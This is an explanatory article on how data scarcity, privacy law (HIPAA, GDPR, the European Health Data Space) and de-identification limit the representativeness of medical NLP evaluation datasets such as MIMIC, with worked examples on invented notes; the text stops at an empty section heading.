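# Data scarcity, privacy and annotation cost in medical NLP evaluation datasets

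## What medical language datasets test, and what makes one representative

Medical natural language processing (medical NLP) is the use of software to read or write medical text. It includes older programs that extract diagnoses from doctors' notes and, more recently, large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, which can answer clinical questions in free text. Much medical text is in the electronic health record (EHR), where a hospital or clinic keeps a patient's notes, billing codes, test results, medications and links to images. Clinical notes are the free-text part of the record, which doctors, nurses and other staff write during care for colleagues who know the abbreviations.

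Researchers compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed dataset with a scoring rule. Each item has a reference label, the answer they score a system's output against. They often call this label the gold standard, but the name overstates its reliability, since the label is what one or more annotators, or a hospital's billing office, wrote down.

### One note and three tasks

Here is an invented note in the usual style of a hospital admission:

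> 68F, T2DM, HTN, HFrEF. 3 d worsening SOB + leg swelling. Denies CP. Ran out of furosemide last wk. Father MI at 60. CXR: pulm edema. A/P: acute on chronic HFrEF. Furosemide 40 mg IV BID, daily weights. Hold metformin.

In plain English, a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and a heart that pumps weakly has been getting more breathless for three days, and her legs have swollen. She has no chest pain. She ran out of furosemide, a drug that clears excess fluid, and her X-ray shows fluid in the lungs. Her father had a heart attack at 60. The doctor diagnoses a flare of her heart failure, orders furosemide to be given into a vein twice a day and pauses her diabetes drug.

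In an extraction task, the system turns statements in a clinical note into a list. Suppose the list is the patient's medical history, and the reference labels are diabetes, high blood pressure and heart failure. The system finds diabetes and heart failure, misses high blood pressure, and wrongly adds a heart attack that the patient's father had. Two of its three entries are correct, so its precision is two thirds. It found two of the three reference labels, so its recall is also two thirds. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is therefore two thirds.

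In a coding task, the system picks codes from a standard catalogue, usually a version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for billing and statistics. In the American edition, the flare of heart failure is I50.23. High blood pressure on its own would be I10, but American rules require coders to assume it is linked to the heart failure unless the doctor has written otherwise, so the correct code is I11.0, hypertensive heart disease with heart failure. The system has to know this rule because it cannot work out the code from the note alone.

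Question answering is harder to score because a correct answer can be worded in different ways. If the question is why a patient's heart failure got worse, the expected answer is that she ran out of furosemide, which the reader has to infer from separate sentences. A clinician, or another language model in the clinician's place, then has to judge whether "she missed her diuretic" counts as a match. Exam questions avoid this difficulty by listing the options. MedQA, a widely used benchmark of questions from US medical licensing exams, pairs a short, tidy invented case (an exam vignette) with a question and several possible answers.

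Performance varies a good deal between such tasks. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models of the time on 35 medical benchmarks. The models did best on a benchmark for extracting specific information from clinical notes, while assigning ICD-10 codes to notes was among their weakest tasks. The benchmarks use different scoring rules, so the gap between two scores doesn't cleanly measure a difference in difficulty. Still, a claim that a model "understands clinical notes" means little unless it specifies the task.

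### Representative of what

A score is useful outside the test only if people can use it to estimate how well a model will work on their own patients, documents and tasks. A dataset is representative to the degree that its mix of the three matches the mix in this target population.

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace other senses of "representative", from "typical", through a proportionate match between sample and population, to general coverage or inclusiveness. A sample can easily meet one of these senses and fail another. For example, a set of 100 notes, one from each of 100 specialties and subspecialties, covers medicine broadly but does not match the proportions of any hospital. Rudolph, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *What does it mean to be "representative"?*, define the term by its purpose, so that a study is representative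 if its estimate generalises to the target population. The estimate may generalise because of how the researchers drew the sample, because they report separate estimates for subgroups, or because they adjust the result statistically. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* objects that this definition gives scientists little help in working out whether a particular result will generalise.

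The objection is fair, and it is a reason to compare the dataset's mix with the target population's, which one can at least count. This requires counts for both. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown.

Whether a dataset is representative also depends on which target population is chosen. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* distinguishes the source population, from which a sample comes, from the target population, to which the conclusions should apply, and gives the example of a drug for pre-menopausal women. A trial of that drug should not include men or older women. Similarly, a dataset for testing a children's hospital's software should contain only children, even though they differ from the general population. *Moving From Representativeness Toward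 Transportability* calls random sampling neither necessary nor sufficient for findings to apply to a target population. A random sample of one hospital's notes represents that hospital's notes from the years sampled, but may not represent notes from other hospitals or years.

A dataset can have representative patients but unrepresentative documents or tasks, so each needs its own check. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks. A language model labeled most of the questions, and two physicians who reviewed a sample of 80 found the labels reasonable in 97% of cases.

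The team found that 4.6% of questions explicitly concerned people over 65 and 6.4% concerned children. In the United States, people aged 65 and over make 550 office visits per 100 people a year, compared with 173 for those aged 18 to 44. The 4.6% is probably an undercount, because an older person who asks about a rash without giving an age isn't counted. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of questions, and text copied from a health record, such as a discharge summary, appeared in 0.6%.

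Managing chronic disease accounted for 5.5% of benchmark questions but 39% of visits to doctors' offices, and preventive care for 2.7% of questions but 23% of visits. Acute symptoms made up about 24% of both. Much of the remainder in the benchmarks was general health education. Office visits are an imperfect comparison because people do not bring the same things to a chatbot as to a doctor. The figures are therefore more useful for judging whether the benchmarks represent primary care than whether they resemble chatbot traffic.

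Checking the mix of tasks also requires a list of tasks. For *MedHELM*, Bedi and colleagues worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 clinical tasks in 22 subcategories, from writing progress notes to identifying billing codes. Their 35 benchmarks cover every subcategory, but 15 of the 22 have only one benchmark each. Covering every subcategory doesn't determine how much weight each task should carry in an overall score.

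Chasalow and Levy describe a "universal representativeness ideal", a proportionate match on every variable at once. They explain that no dataset can achieve it because the match would also have to hold for every combination of variables. Gaps in these combinations are easy to miss. For example, of the 73 questions about suicidal thoughts that Rajkomar and colleagues counted, 62 came from a collection of posts to a medical forum. Only nine came from the newer group of benchmarks, which includes the simulated conversations that most resemble a chatbot's actual use.

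### Size, realism and difficulty are different things

A larger dataset reduces sampling error, but if the extra items are drawn in the same lopsided way, the mix stays lopsided. *What's more general than a whole population?* argues that even data on every member of a population support conclusions about a target population only to the extent that the first represents the second. Larger datasets may also be checked less thoroughly. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks that range from 308 questions to 300,901. The smallest consists of detailed cases with expert explanations, while the largest relies mainly on automated validation.

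A dataset is realistic if each item resembles actual work. *PhysicianBench* (2026) has a good claim to realism because its 100 tasks come from real consultation cases and software agents must complete them inside an EHR environment. All 100 are the kind of work a specialist does when a colleague sends an electronic request for advice. They include no discharge summaries or other inpatient work, so however realistic they are, they provide little evidence about performance on a hospital ward.

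Making a dataset harder can make it less representative. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MedXpertQA and MedAgentsBench were made harder by filtering questions based on how often language models answered them correctly. This separates strong models from weak ones, but the mix of remaining questions depends on which ones particular models often got wrong at the time, rather than on the patients clinics see. A model that scores 50% on such a set could be much more accurate on ordinary cases.

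### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Take a system that gives the right answer on 90% of inpatient notes, from patients staying in hospital, and 70% of outpatient notes, from clinic visits. Its test set is 80% inpatient, so its score is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%.

A clinic then adopts the system. Only 10% of the notes there are inpatient notes, and the same system is right on

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%.

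The system has not changed. The drop of 14 points is the shift in the inpatient share (70 percentage points) multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of note (20 points). If the system handled both kinds equally well, the lopsided test set would not have affected the measured accuracy.

Someone who knows the clinic's mix can work out the 72% in advance by reweighting. They multiply the accuracy in each group, *a*<sub>g</sub>, by that group's share of the target population, *w*<sub>g</sub>, and add up the results, so the expected score is Σ *w*<sub>g</sub>*a*<sub>g</sub>. Reweighting is an old idea. Chasalow and Levy recount that in 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the method of sampling and estimation instead of the sample. By that definition, a sample can be disproportionate, provided the statistician knows each unit's chance of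 selection and weights accordingly.

Reweighting requires the accuracy in each group, because the overall score alone is almost no guide to accuracy in the clinic. A score of 86% on this test set could come from 100% on inpatient notes and 30% on outpatient notes, which would mean 37% in the clinic. It could also come from 82.5% on inpatient notes and 100% on outpatient notes, which would mean 98% in the clinic.

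The mix of notes can also change which system ranks higher. A second system that is right on 80% of notes of each kind scores lower than the first on the test set (80% to 86%) but higher in the clinic (80% to 72%). The mix cannot change the ranking when one system is better on every kind of note.

The calculation also assumes that accuracy within each group is the same in the clinic as in the test. This may not hold, since outpatient notes from a cancer centre may have little in common with those from a village practice, even though both count as the same group.

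Reweighting fails when a group is missing from the data. Suppose a fifth of another clinic's notes concern children and the test set contains none. If the system is right on 72% of that clinic's adult notes, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 72% plus 0.2 times its unknown accuracy on children's notes, which puts it anywhere from 57.6% to 77.6%. Reweighting can't narrow that range because there is no result for children to weight. An evaluator can assume that children's notes resemble adults', but that assumption has to come from outside the dataset. If the test set contains only a few notes from a group, reweighting is possible, but the group's accuracy is estimated from just those notes.

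### What evaluations use

Several reviews have counted how often researchers test language models on real patient data. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that 5% of 519 studies did so. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,048 of 4,609 studies (23%) used real patient data, while 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reported that 60% of the 100 most cited papers used public benchmarks made from medical exams and 40% used hospital data. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) searched only for studies on original EHR data and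 found 196.

| Review | What it counted | Period | Real patient data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | Studies of LLMs in health care, including preprints | January 2022 to February 2024 | 5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Peer-reviewed studies in clinical medicine | January 2022 to September 2025 | 23% |
| Alaa and colleagues | The 100 most cited of 361 open-access papers | Five years | 40% |
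| Du and colleagues | Peer-reviewed studies of generative LLMs on English-language records | January 2023 to November 2024 | All, by the rule for inclusion |

Timing explains part of the spread. The search by Bedi and colleagues ended fifteen months after the release of ChatGPT, when researchers could test it on exam questions in an afternoon but needed permission to test it on patient records. Work on patient data probably also takes longer to publish. The most cited papers are skewed in a different way, because citations take time to build up and favour well-known work, and a five-year window includes models older than ChatGPT.

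Definitions account for some of the remaining difference. Chen and colleagues sorted studies into three classes. Alaa and colleagues used two, and their appendix counts expert-written vignettes and simulated patient interactions as "constructed" data, along with synthetic data in general. Their 60% is therefore more reliable as the share of studies without hospital data than as the share that used exams. Bedi and colleagues classified studies mainly from titles and abstracts, so they could have missed some patient data mentioned only in a methods section. The gap between 5% and 23% does not measure growth in the use of patient data since early 2024, though that use may well have grown.

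It also matters whether a review counts studies or benchmarks. Gong and colleagues counted benchmarks, and classed 21 of the 39 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as hybrids. The practice group includes HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 simulated health conversations, so a test of practice in this scheme need not use patient records.

In all three reviews that did not select for patient data, most evaluations did not use it. The tasks were also narrow. Of the 519 studies that Bedi and colleagues reviewed, 44.5% tested medical knowledge, for instance with licensing questions, and only one dealt with billing codes. Chen and colleagues found that only 19 of the 1,048 studies with patient data were prospective randomised trials, and that at least a quarter of all the studies they reviewed had samples smaller than 30. They also found that how well models did compared with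 humans depended strongly on how realistic the task was, which is one reason the number of studies using patient data matters.

### The argument from scarcity

A common explanation for this pattern starts from the cost of the raw materials. As a set of premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Patient records are confidential, so hospitals release few of them, and often only under conditions.
2. Reference labels take clinicians' time, which is expensive, so the makers of datasets can afford few of them.
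3. The makers therefore use what they can get: records from a few hospitals, small samples, exam questions and invented cases, often in text alone.
4. The mix of patients, documents and tasks in such datasets differs from the mix in the target population.
5. Systems perform unequally across those patients, documents and tasks.
6. A score from such a dataset is therefore weaker evidence about the target population than a score from a representative one.

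Of the 35 benchmarks in *MedHELM*, 14 are public, seven are open only to approved users and 14 are private. Bedi and colleagues withheld the private benchmarks partly because of privacy and regulation, but also to keep the test items out of models' training data, a reason that would remain even if privacy law were reformed. On labels, Du and colleagues say that expert review of model output becomes more labour-intensive and costly as datasets grow.

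It is less certain that data scarcity explains the reliance on exam questions. Exams are cheap and come with answers, but they are also used for other reasons. Gong and colleagues mention that clinicians already know what passing a licensing exam means, and Alaa and colleagues attribute the reliance to a tendency to think of models as if they were people. If they are right, the reliance on exams would continue even if medical records were freely available.

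A skewed mix of notes distorts a benchmark score only if the system does better on one kind of note than the other. Evidence of a skewed mix does not establish that performance differs. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that benchmarks provide no evidence on whether models do worse on the groups those benchmarks neglect.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes the gap between test results and performance in use to unstated assumptions, for example that patients ask clear questions one at a time, rather than to poor benchmark design. Benchmarks cannot settle some of these assumptions, such as that a proxy outcome is similar to the real one. That would limit what better access to records could achieve, since a perfectly representative set of notes might still score the wrong outcome. The mix still matters, though. Anyone who applies the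 86% from the test set to the clinic is making another unstated assumption, that the difference in mix has no effect.

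## How privacy rules and de-identification limit which records can be used

Clinical notes are abundant, but few are available for outside evaluators to read and score and for others to check. In the United States, the data vendor HealthVerity advertises a de-identified dataset built from over 2.5 billion notes. Xu and Dray (2025), in *Federated Learning for ICD Classification with Lightweight Models and Pretrained Embeddings*, describe training an earlier language model on more than 300,000 emergency department notes, only part of one French hospital's records. Legal and privacy constraints then stopped them from extending the work to other hospitals, a situation they call "the paradox of abundant but isolated data".

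*Natural language processing for geriatric syndromes* (Rahman, Guellil and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 studies that used NLP to find conditions common in old age, such as falls, delirium and frailty, in patient records. Only one study had released its dataset publicly, and that dataset is in Brazilian Portuguese. Two more offered access on request. Most used private datasets that stay with the institution holding them, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests or try a newer system on the same notes.

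### What American law lets hospitals release

The Privacy Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects health information that identifies a patient or could reasonably be used to do so. It does not restrict de-identified records, from which a hospital has removed or replaced details that could identify the patient. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recognises two methods of de-identification, Safe Harbor and expert determination.

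Safe Harbor is a checklist. The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier that relate to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people
- all parts of dates except the year, and ages over 89, which become "90 or older"
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
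- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- web addresses and IP addresses
- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers
- full-face photographs
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. HHS gives the example of a patient who gave birth to an unusually large number of babies, which the press reported that year. A hospital that knew of the coverage could delete every name, date and number and still not meet the standard. The checklist applies to free text as well as database fields, although identifiers are much harder to find in free text. It does not require hospitals to remove doctors' names.

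Under expert determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude, and document, that there is only a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify a patient. HHS sets no numerical threshold because the risk depends on who receives the data and what else they can look up. By the estimates it cites, over half of US residents have a unique combination of birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code, and a voter register may list all three next to a name. About 0.04% have a unique combination of birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code. An expert can therefore keep details that Safe Harbor would remove, such as precise locations, if the rest of the dataset is coarse enough.

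### What European law adds

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no equivalent of the checklist. It treats health data as a special category, which organisations may process only under certain exceptions, including one for scientific research. The regulation still covers pseudonymised data, in which identifying details have been replaced but could be restored with a key or other extra information. It exempts data only if they are anonymous, meaning that nobody can identify the person by any means that people are reasonably likely to use.

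A de-identified note can be free of HIPAA's restrictions and still count as personal data in Europe. HIPAA lets a hospital keep a code that links the note to the original record, provided that the code is not derived from information about the patient and the hospital does not disclose how to reverse it. Under the GDPR, a hospital that keeps such a code still holds personal data.

It is less clear whether pseudonymised data is personal data for a recipient who lacks the key, and the EU has been reconsidering the question. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data, partly to settle how to treat pseudonymised data. The IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, reported in February that a leaked draft from the member states had dropped the new definition. A Council of the EU draft from May instead included an explanatory passage citing Court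 of Justice rulings that a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort. On this view, the same notes could be personal data for the hospital but not for a researcher who has no lawful or practical way to identify anyone.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. These changes were not yet law, since the Council still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

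The European Health Data Space regulation, a separate law in force since 26 March 2025, sets up a common route to health records for research and other "secondary use". According to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, a researcher will apply to a health data access body for a permit, then work on the data in a secure computing environment from which nobody may download personal data. The researcher will receive pseudonymised data only if anonymised data would not serve the purpose. Patients can opt out, although some important public-interest uses may override their choice. The regulation also forbids attempting to re-identify patients.

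The Commission has until March 2027 to adopt several of the detailed rules. Secondary use begins in March 2029 for EHR data and in March 2031 for the remaining categories, such as genomic data. Countries outside the EU can apply to join the scheme's network from March 2035. KEI (2026), a non-profit group, explains that applicants from outside the European Economic Area will qualify only if their country has joined or has been recognized as giving Europeans reciprocal access.

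The scheme could widen access to notes considerably without producing any public benchmarks. An evaluator could test a system on pseudonymised notes from several countries and take away the scores, but the system would have to run inside the secure environment and the notes would have to stay there. *Anonymisation, pseudonymisation and secure processing environments*, a legal analysis, describes several of the regulation's concepts as ambiguously defined and its governance as untested, so it is hard to predict how easily evaluators will get permits.

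### From the ward to the researcher

*MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes how a large collection of clinical notes from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston was prepared. The hospital's ethics board reviewed the project and waived informed consent. The team ran two de-identification programs on the notes, one based on hand-written rules and the other on a neural network, and removed everything that either program flagged. They also reviewed discharge summaries by hand and found no remaining identifiers. The collection has 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, along with 2.3 million radiology reports.

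MIMIC-IV-Note is gated, so only approved users who accept its conditions can read it. Applicants complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement with PhysioNet, the repository that distributes the dataset. Under the licence (PhysioNet, 2026), users promise not to identify anyone, not to share the data, and to use them only for scientific research. They must also report any identifier they find, which provides a further check on the de-identification software.

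In June 2026, PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) warned people applying for access to expect significant delays because of staffing changes in the research group that reviews applications. Benchmarks built from MIMIC notes are subject to the same access restrictions. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tell anyone who adds questions or labels to treat the result as sensitive and to share it only on PhysioNet, under the original agreement.

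Many hospitals release no notes at all. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) used 4,770 notes from Antwerp University Hospital. The ethics committee waived individual consent, and the project relied on the GDPR's exception for research. Identifiable notes stayed in the hospital's secured computing environment. The team also tested its de-identification software on notes from a general practice, but the two sites exchanged no identifiable data and the team shared only the overall results. Other researchers can download the team's synthetic test set, but they cannot check the software on the Antwerp notes.

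### Gated notes and commercial models

Researchers who have permission to read a clinical note may still not be allowed to send it to some models. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) states that the user agreement prohibits giving third parties access to the data, which includes sending notes through an API to a model on a company's servers. PhysioNet strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own machines.

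The notice requires researchers who do use a cloud service to verify that it keeps no data, does not train on the data and allows no human review. PhysioNet cautions that even a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because a service may log or cache text internally. It says researchers should not use a service if they cannot fully verify what it does. PhysioNet's earlier notice, *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), contained the same prohibition but suggested specific services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. The 2025 notice endorses none, and PhysioNet's news for 2026 lists no newer policy.

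The notice prohibits API use and then gives conditions for it, so two careful universities could read it differently. The safest choice is to test only models with downloadable weights. A comparison on MIMIC notes may therefore leave out leading commercial models, and the winner is the best of those the researchers felt able to run. A language model that grades the answers often has to read the note as well, so a commercial grader needs the same clearance as a commercial model under test.

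### De-identifying a note, step by step

Here is another invented note:

> 14 Mar 2025. Anna Keller, 91, retired headteacher, lives in Millbrook. Started amlodipine 27 Feb, fell 2 Mar. BP 104/58. No sign of Parkinson's. Obstetric history: quadruplets. Daughter Ruth, phone 555-0142, will bring her back 28 Mar.

Amlodipine lowers blood pressure. The patient's blood pressure is now rather low, and she fell three days after starting the drug, so a doctor would consider whether the drug caused the fall.

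The software first has to find the identifiers. Nine items are clearly on the Safe Harbor list: four dates, two names, an age over 89, a town and a telephone number. Rules work well for regular patterns such as telephone numbers, and lists of known names and towns catch many other identifiers. A neural network can also use context, for instance that a word after "daughter" is probably a name. The software could mistake "Parkinson's" for a surname and remove it, although it is a diagnosis that should stay.

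The software then replaces what it found. It can insert a tag such as "DATE" or "NAME", or a blank. Johnson and colleagues replaced every identifier in MIMIC-IV-Note, whatever its kind, with three underscores. In that style, the second sentence of the example becomes `Started amlodipine ___, fell ___.` A reader can no longer tell whether the fall came three days or three years after the drug.

Software can instead substitute invented names and shift the dates. Suppose that it moves all of this patient's dates back by 392 days:

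> 16 Feb 2024. Maria Brandt, 90 or older, retired headteacher, lives in Ashby. Started amlodipine 1 Feb, fell 4 Feb. BP 104/58. No sign of Parkinson's. Obstetric history: quadruplets. Daughter Clara, phone 555-0187, will bring her back 1 Mar.

The three-day interval between the drug and the fall is preserved. Substitutes also give some protection when the software misses a real name, since a reader cannot easily tell it from the invented ones around it.

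Hellemans and colleagues point out that weekday and holiday patterns can help an attacker work out how far dates have been shifted. In the Antwerp corpus, for example, staff wrote 91.4% of notes from Monday to Friday. A shift of 392 days, or exactly 56 weeks, preserves weekdays, which helps researchers study weekend care but leaves this pattern intact. The team recommends a separate shift for each patient or hospital stay, of more than a year in either direction where feasible.

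The altered note still describes a retired headteacher of at least 90 who had quadruplets. Anyone from her town might recognise her. To prevent that, the hospital would have to remove the obstetric history or the occupation, but a search for names and numbers would flag neither.

### How many identifiers get through

MedDeID, the software that Hellemans and colleagues built, runs inside a hospital and can learn from either the hospital's own annotated notes or synthetic ones. The team scored it by character. If *G* is the set of identifying characters in the notes and *R* is the set that the software removed, then

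recall = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G*|.

If the software removed "Keller" from the example and left "Anna", its recall on that name would be 6 out of 10 characters, or 60%. The team did not count characters that identify nobody by themselves, such as those in titles and punctuation.

| System | Recall on 300 hospital notes | Recall on 100 primary-care notes |
|---|---|---|
| MedDeID trained on hospital notes | 98.9% | 87.0% |
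| MedDeID trained on synthetic notes | 96.1% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose language model | 84.2% | 60.8% |
| DEDUCE, an older rule-based program for Dutch | 75.9% | 57.2% |

On the hospital notes, the version of MedDeID trained there was about as thorough as the two physician annotators, who reached 98.8% and 98.5%. The physicians had also decided the reference labels together, so the comparison does not show that the software is as good as a doctor.

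All the systems did worse on the primary-care notes, although one physician labeled all of those notes, so differences in labeling may explain part of the gap. The hospital-trained version had apparently learned the hospital's conventions along with the task. Its recall dropped by 19.2 percentage points when the team changed the format of patients' names in a set of synthetic notes. The version trained on synthetic notes lost at most 4.6 points in any such experiment. A hospital that buys de-identification software has reason to test it on its own notes before releasing any, even if the software scored very well elsewhere.

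De-identification tools are better established for English. Johnson and colleagues cite 99.9% recall on radiology reports for the method used to de-identify MIMIC-IV-Note. Hellemans and colleagues describe Philter, a program that the University of California, San Francisco has used to give more than 600 researchers access to over 130 million de-identified notes from 2.75 million patients. An external audit found no leftover identifiers except dates. It estimated that shifted dates left fewer than 0.025% of patients at risk of re-identification, which is still up to about 690 people.

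High recall on individual identifiers can leave many notes with something in them. Suppose that each note has 40 identifiers and the software finds each with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The chance that a note comes out fully clean is

0.99<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.67.

If each note contained 40 identifiers and de-identification software had a 99% chance of finding each one independently, about a third of notes would still contain at least one identifier. If the software found 99.9% of identifiers, about 96% of notes would be clean. To get 99% of notes clean, it would have to find about 99.975% of identifiers.

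The figure of 40 is realistic for some notes. The Antwerp team marked 4,010 identifiers in the 100 primary-care notes, or about 40 per note, compared with about 14 per hospital note. The assumption that misses are independent is less realistic, because a program that misses an unusual surname once is likely to miss it again in the same note. With 40 identifiers per note and a 1% miss rate, a note has 0.4 misses on average. If no note had more than one miss, 60% of notes would be clean. If all the misses were in notes where the software missed every identifier, 99% would be clean. The miss rate in this calculation cannot be taken directly from MedDeID's recall, which is measured in characters rather than whole identifiers.

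A leftover identifier does not necessarily reveal the patient. A surname and telephone number together probably would, but a date alone is useful only to someone who can match it to another source. Hellemans and colleagues therefore warn against treating recall as the probability of re-identification.

### What a test loses

Safe Harbor removes the day and month from every date, so such notes can hardly support test questions about whether a symptom began before or after a new drug, unless the text states the order. It also removes towns, which matter when a patient has a disease found only in certain regions or lives hours from a hospital. It groups everyone aged 90 or older into one category, but coarse ages cause more trouble for infants. Hellemans and colleagues point out that changing a two-month-old's age to "0 years old" destroys information that a paediatrician needs. MedDeID therefore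 keeps finer ages for infants.

De-identification software also deletes non-identifying text by mistake. On the primary-care notes, the hospital-trained version of MedDeID removed 0.29% of this text, while a general-purpose privacy filter from OpenAI removed 11.46%. If the deleted text includes a drug name or test result, the note may no longer contain the correct answer to a question.

Date shifting can introduce its own errors. When MedDeID processed notes from start to finish, 3.4% of dates and ages in the hospital notes and 6.0% in the primary-care notes were not handled as intended. If only one of two dates in a note is shifted, the interval between them changes. A system could then read the altered note correctly and still be marked wrong, because the annotator worked from the original note.

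Removing identifiers doesn't hide a patient whose rare condition makes them recognisable, so the careful choice may be to leave out the whole record. The dataset then loses cases on which a system is perhaps most likely to fail, and reweighting the remaining records cannot restore them.

Entire types of note may also be missing. MIMIC-IV-Note contains only discharge summaries and radiology reports, although hospital staff also write other notes, such as progress notes and nursing notes. Johnson and colleagues do not attribute this choice to privacy, but they say the cost and complexity of de-identification are often the major barrier to clinical text datasets. HHS notes that narratives about a patient's history or lifestyle are rich in context, which makes them both useful and risky. Rahman and colleagues list progress notes and nursing notes among the places where clinicians describe falls,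 delirium and frailty. A benchmark for these conditions built on MIMIC-IV-Note would have to rely largely on what doctors chose to repeat at discharge.

These losses need not change every score. A system that extracts diagnoses may do just as well without the patient's name, while one that reconstructs the order of events may fail completely without dates. Hellemans and colleagues measured how much text each program removed, but not how the removal affected a clinical task. They say that the usefulness of de-identified notes needs to be evaluated for specific tasks. A hospital could do this by running the same system on its original and de-identified notes and comparing the scores.

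The effect may also not show in a published score. People who write questions for a de-identified dataset will naturally choose ones that can be answered from the remaining text, so a system could score 90% on a benchmark that doesn't test whether it can follow a sequence of dates.

### The case for strict rules and the case for wider access

Clinical notes contain things that patients told a doctor in confidence, and a hospital cannot recall the notes once strangers have copies. HHS acknowledges that both HIPAA de-identification methods leave some risk of identification, and this risk can grow after release as other data sources appear. Some experts therefore certify a dataset as de-identified only for a limited time, although HHS says that copies already released may still be adequately protected after the certification expires. A small risk per patient also adds up across millions of patients.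 Patients who fear exposure may tell their doctors less, which would harm their care and make the notes less accurate.

Even if de-identification worked perfectly, patients could reasonably object to their records being used without consent. The ethics boards in Boston and Antwerp both waived consent. Asking hundreds of thousands of former patients for it would be impractical, and those who replied would probably differ from those who did not, which would make the dataset less representative. The European Health Data Space lets patients opt out, which gives some weight to their objections but could bias the data if certain groups opt out more often.

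Wider access may also serve patients' interests, because a hospital that cannot test a system on realistic notes may discover the system's errors during care. Johnson and colleagues argue that the lack of shared clinical text has slowed progress, and private datasets make published results hard to check. Roger Mark, who helped establish PhysioNet, complained in 2017 that "getting access to clinical and physiological data is extremely difficult". The San Francisco programme is evidence that a hospital system can open a very large collection to hundreds of researchers with little measured risk, at least in English and after an external audit.

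Much of the disagreement is about whether evaluators need copies of the notes or only a way to run tests on them. Copies let anyone inspect the reference labels and find mistakes, which isn't possible with only a score from a closed environment. But copies also spread beyond the control of the hospital that released them. Gated release is a compromise, and its main weakness is that it relies on users to keep their promises.

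Johnson and colleagues cite research, including a UK citizens' jury, that broadly suggests people are willing to share their data, free text included, if it serves the common good. PhysioNet's licence fits that condition better than HIPAA does, because the licence limits the notes to scientific research, while HIPAA lets whoever holds a de-identified note sell it.

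## Which hospitals, languages and patients the available text comes from

Much of the research on clinical notes relies on a few collections from large American teaching hospitals. *A Scoping Review of Publicly Available Language Tasks* (2021) found 47 English-language tasks, published from 2007 to 2021, that used publicly available patient records. MIMIC, a family of databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, supplied text for 15 of them, more than any other source. The review lists another seven under the hospital's own name because researchers also obtained its notes by a second route. Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group now called Mass General Brigham, supplied text for eight. The other frequent sources, such as the Mayo Clinic, were also academic centres that treat complicated referred cases.

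### One hospital in Boston

*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes records of 38,597 adults, defined as patients aged 16 or over, who were in intensive care between 2001 and 2012. Their median age was 65.8, and 11.5% of their hospital admissions ended in death. Diseases of the heart and circulation were the main diagnosis in over a third of their intensive care stays. The database also covers 7,870 newborns, but no patients between infancy and 16.

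*Unstructured clinical notes within the 24 hours since admission* lists 15 categories of notes in MIMIC-III, including those written by nurses, physicians, pharmacists and social workers. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* analysed 1,851,281 MIMIC-III notes, after excluding 231,899 that had no text or no admission data.

MIMIC-IV-Note covers a wider range of patients, since its discharge summaries come from the whole hospital and the emergency department. The notes date from 2008 to 2019, according to the documentation for *MIMIC-IV-Ext-BHC*, a summarisation dataset built from them. But MIMIC-IV-Note lacks nursing notes, so testing a system on those requires the notes of MIMIC-III's intensive care patients, whose records are now at least 14 years old. The years overlap, so some patients probably appear in both collections.

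### The shared tasks

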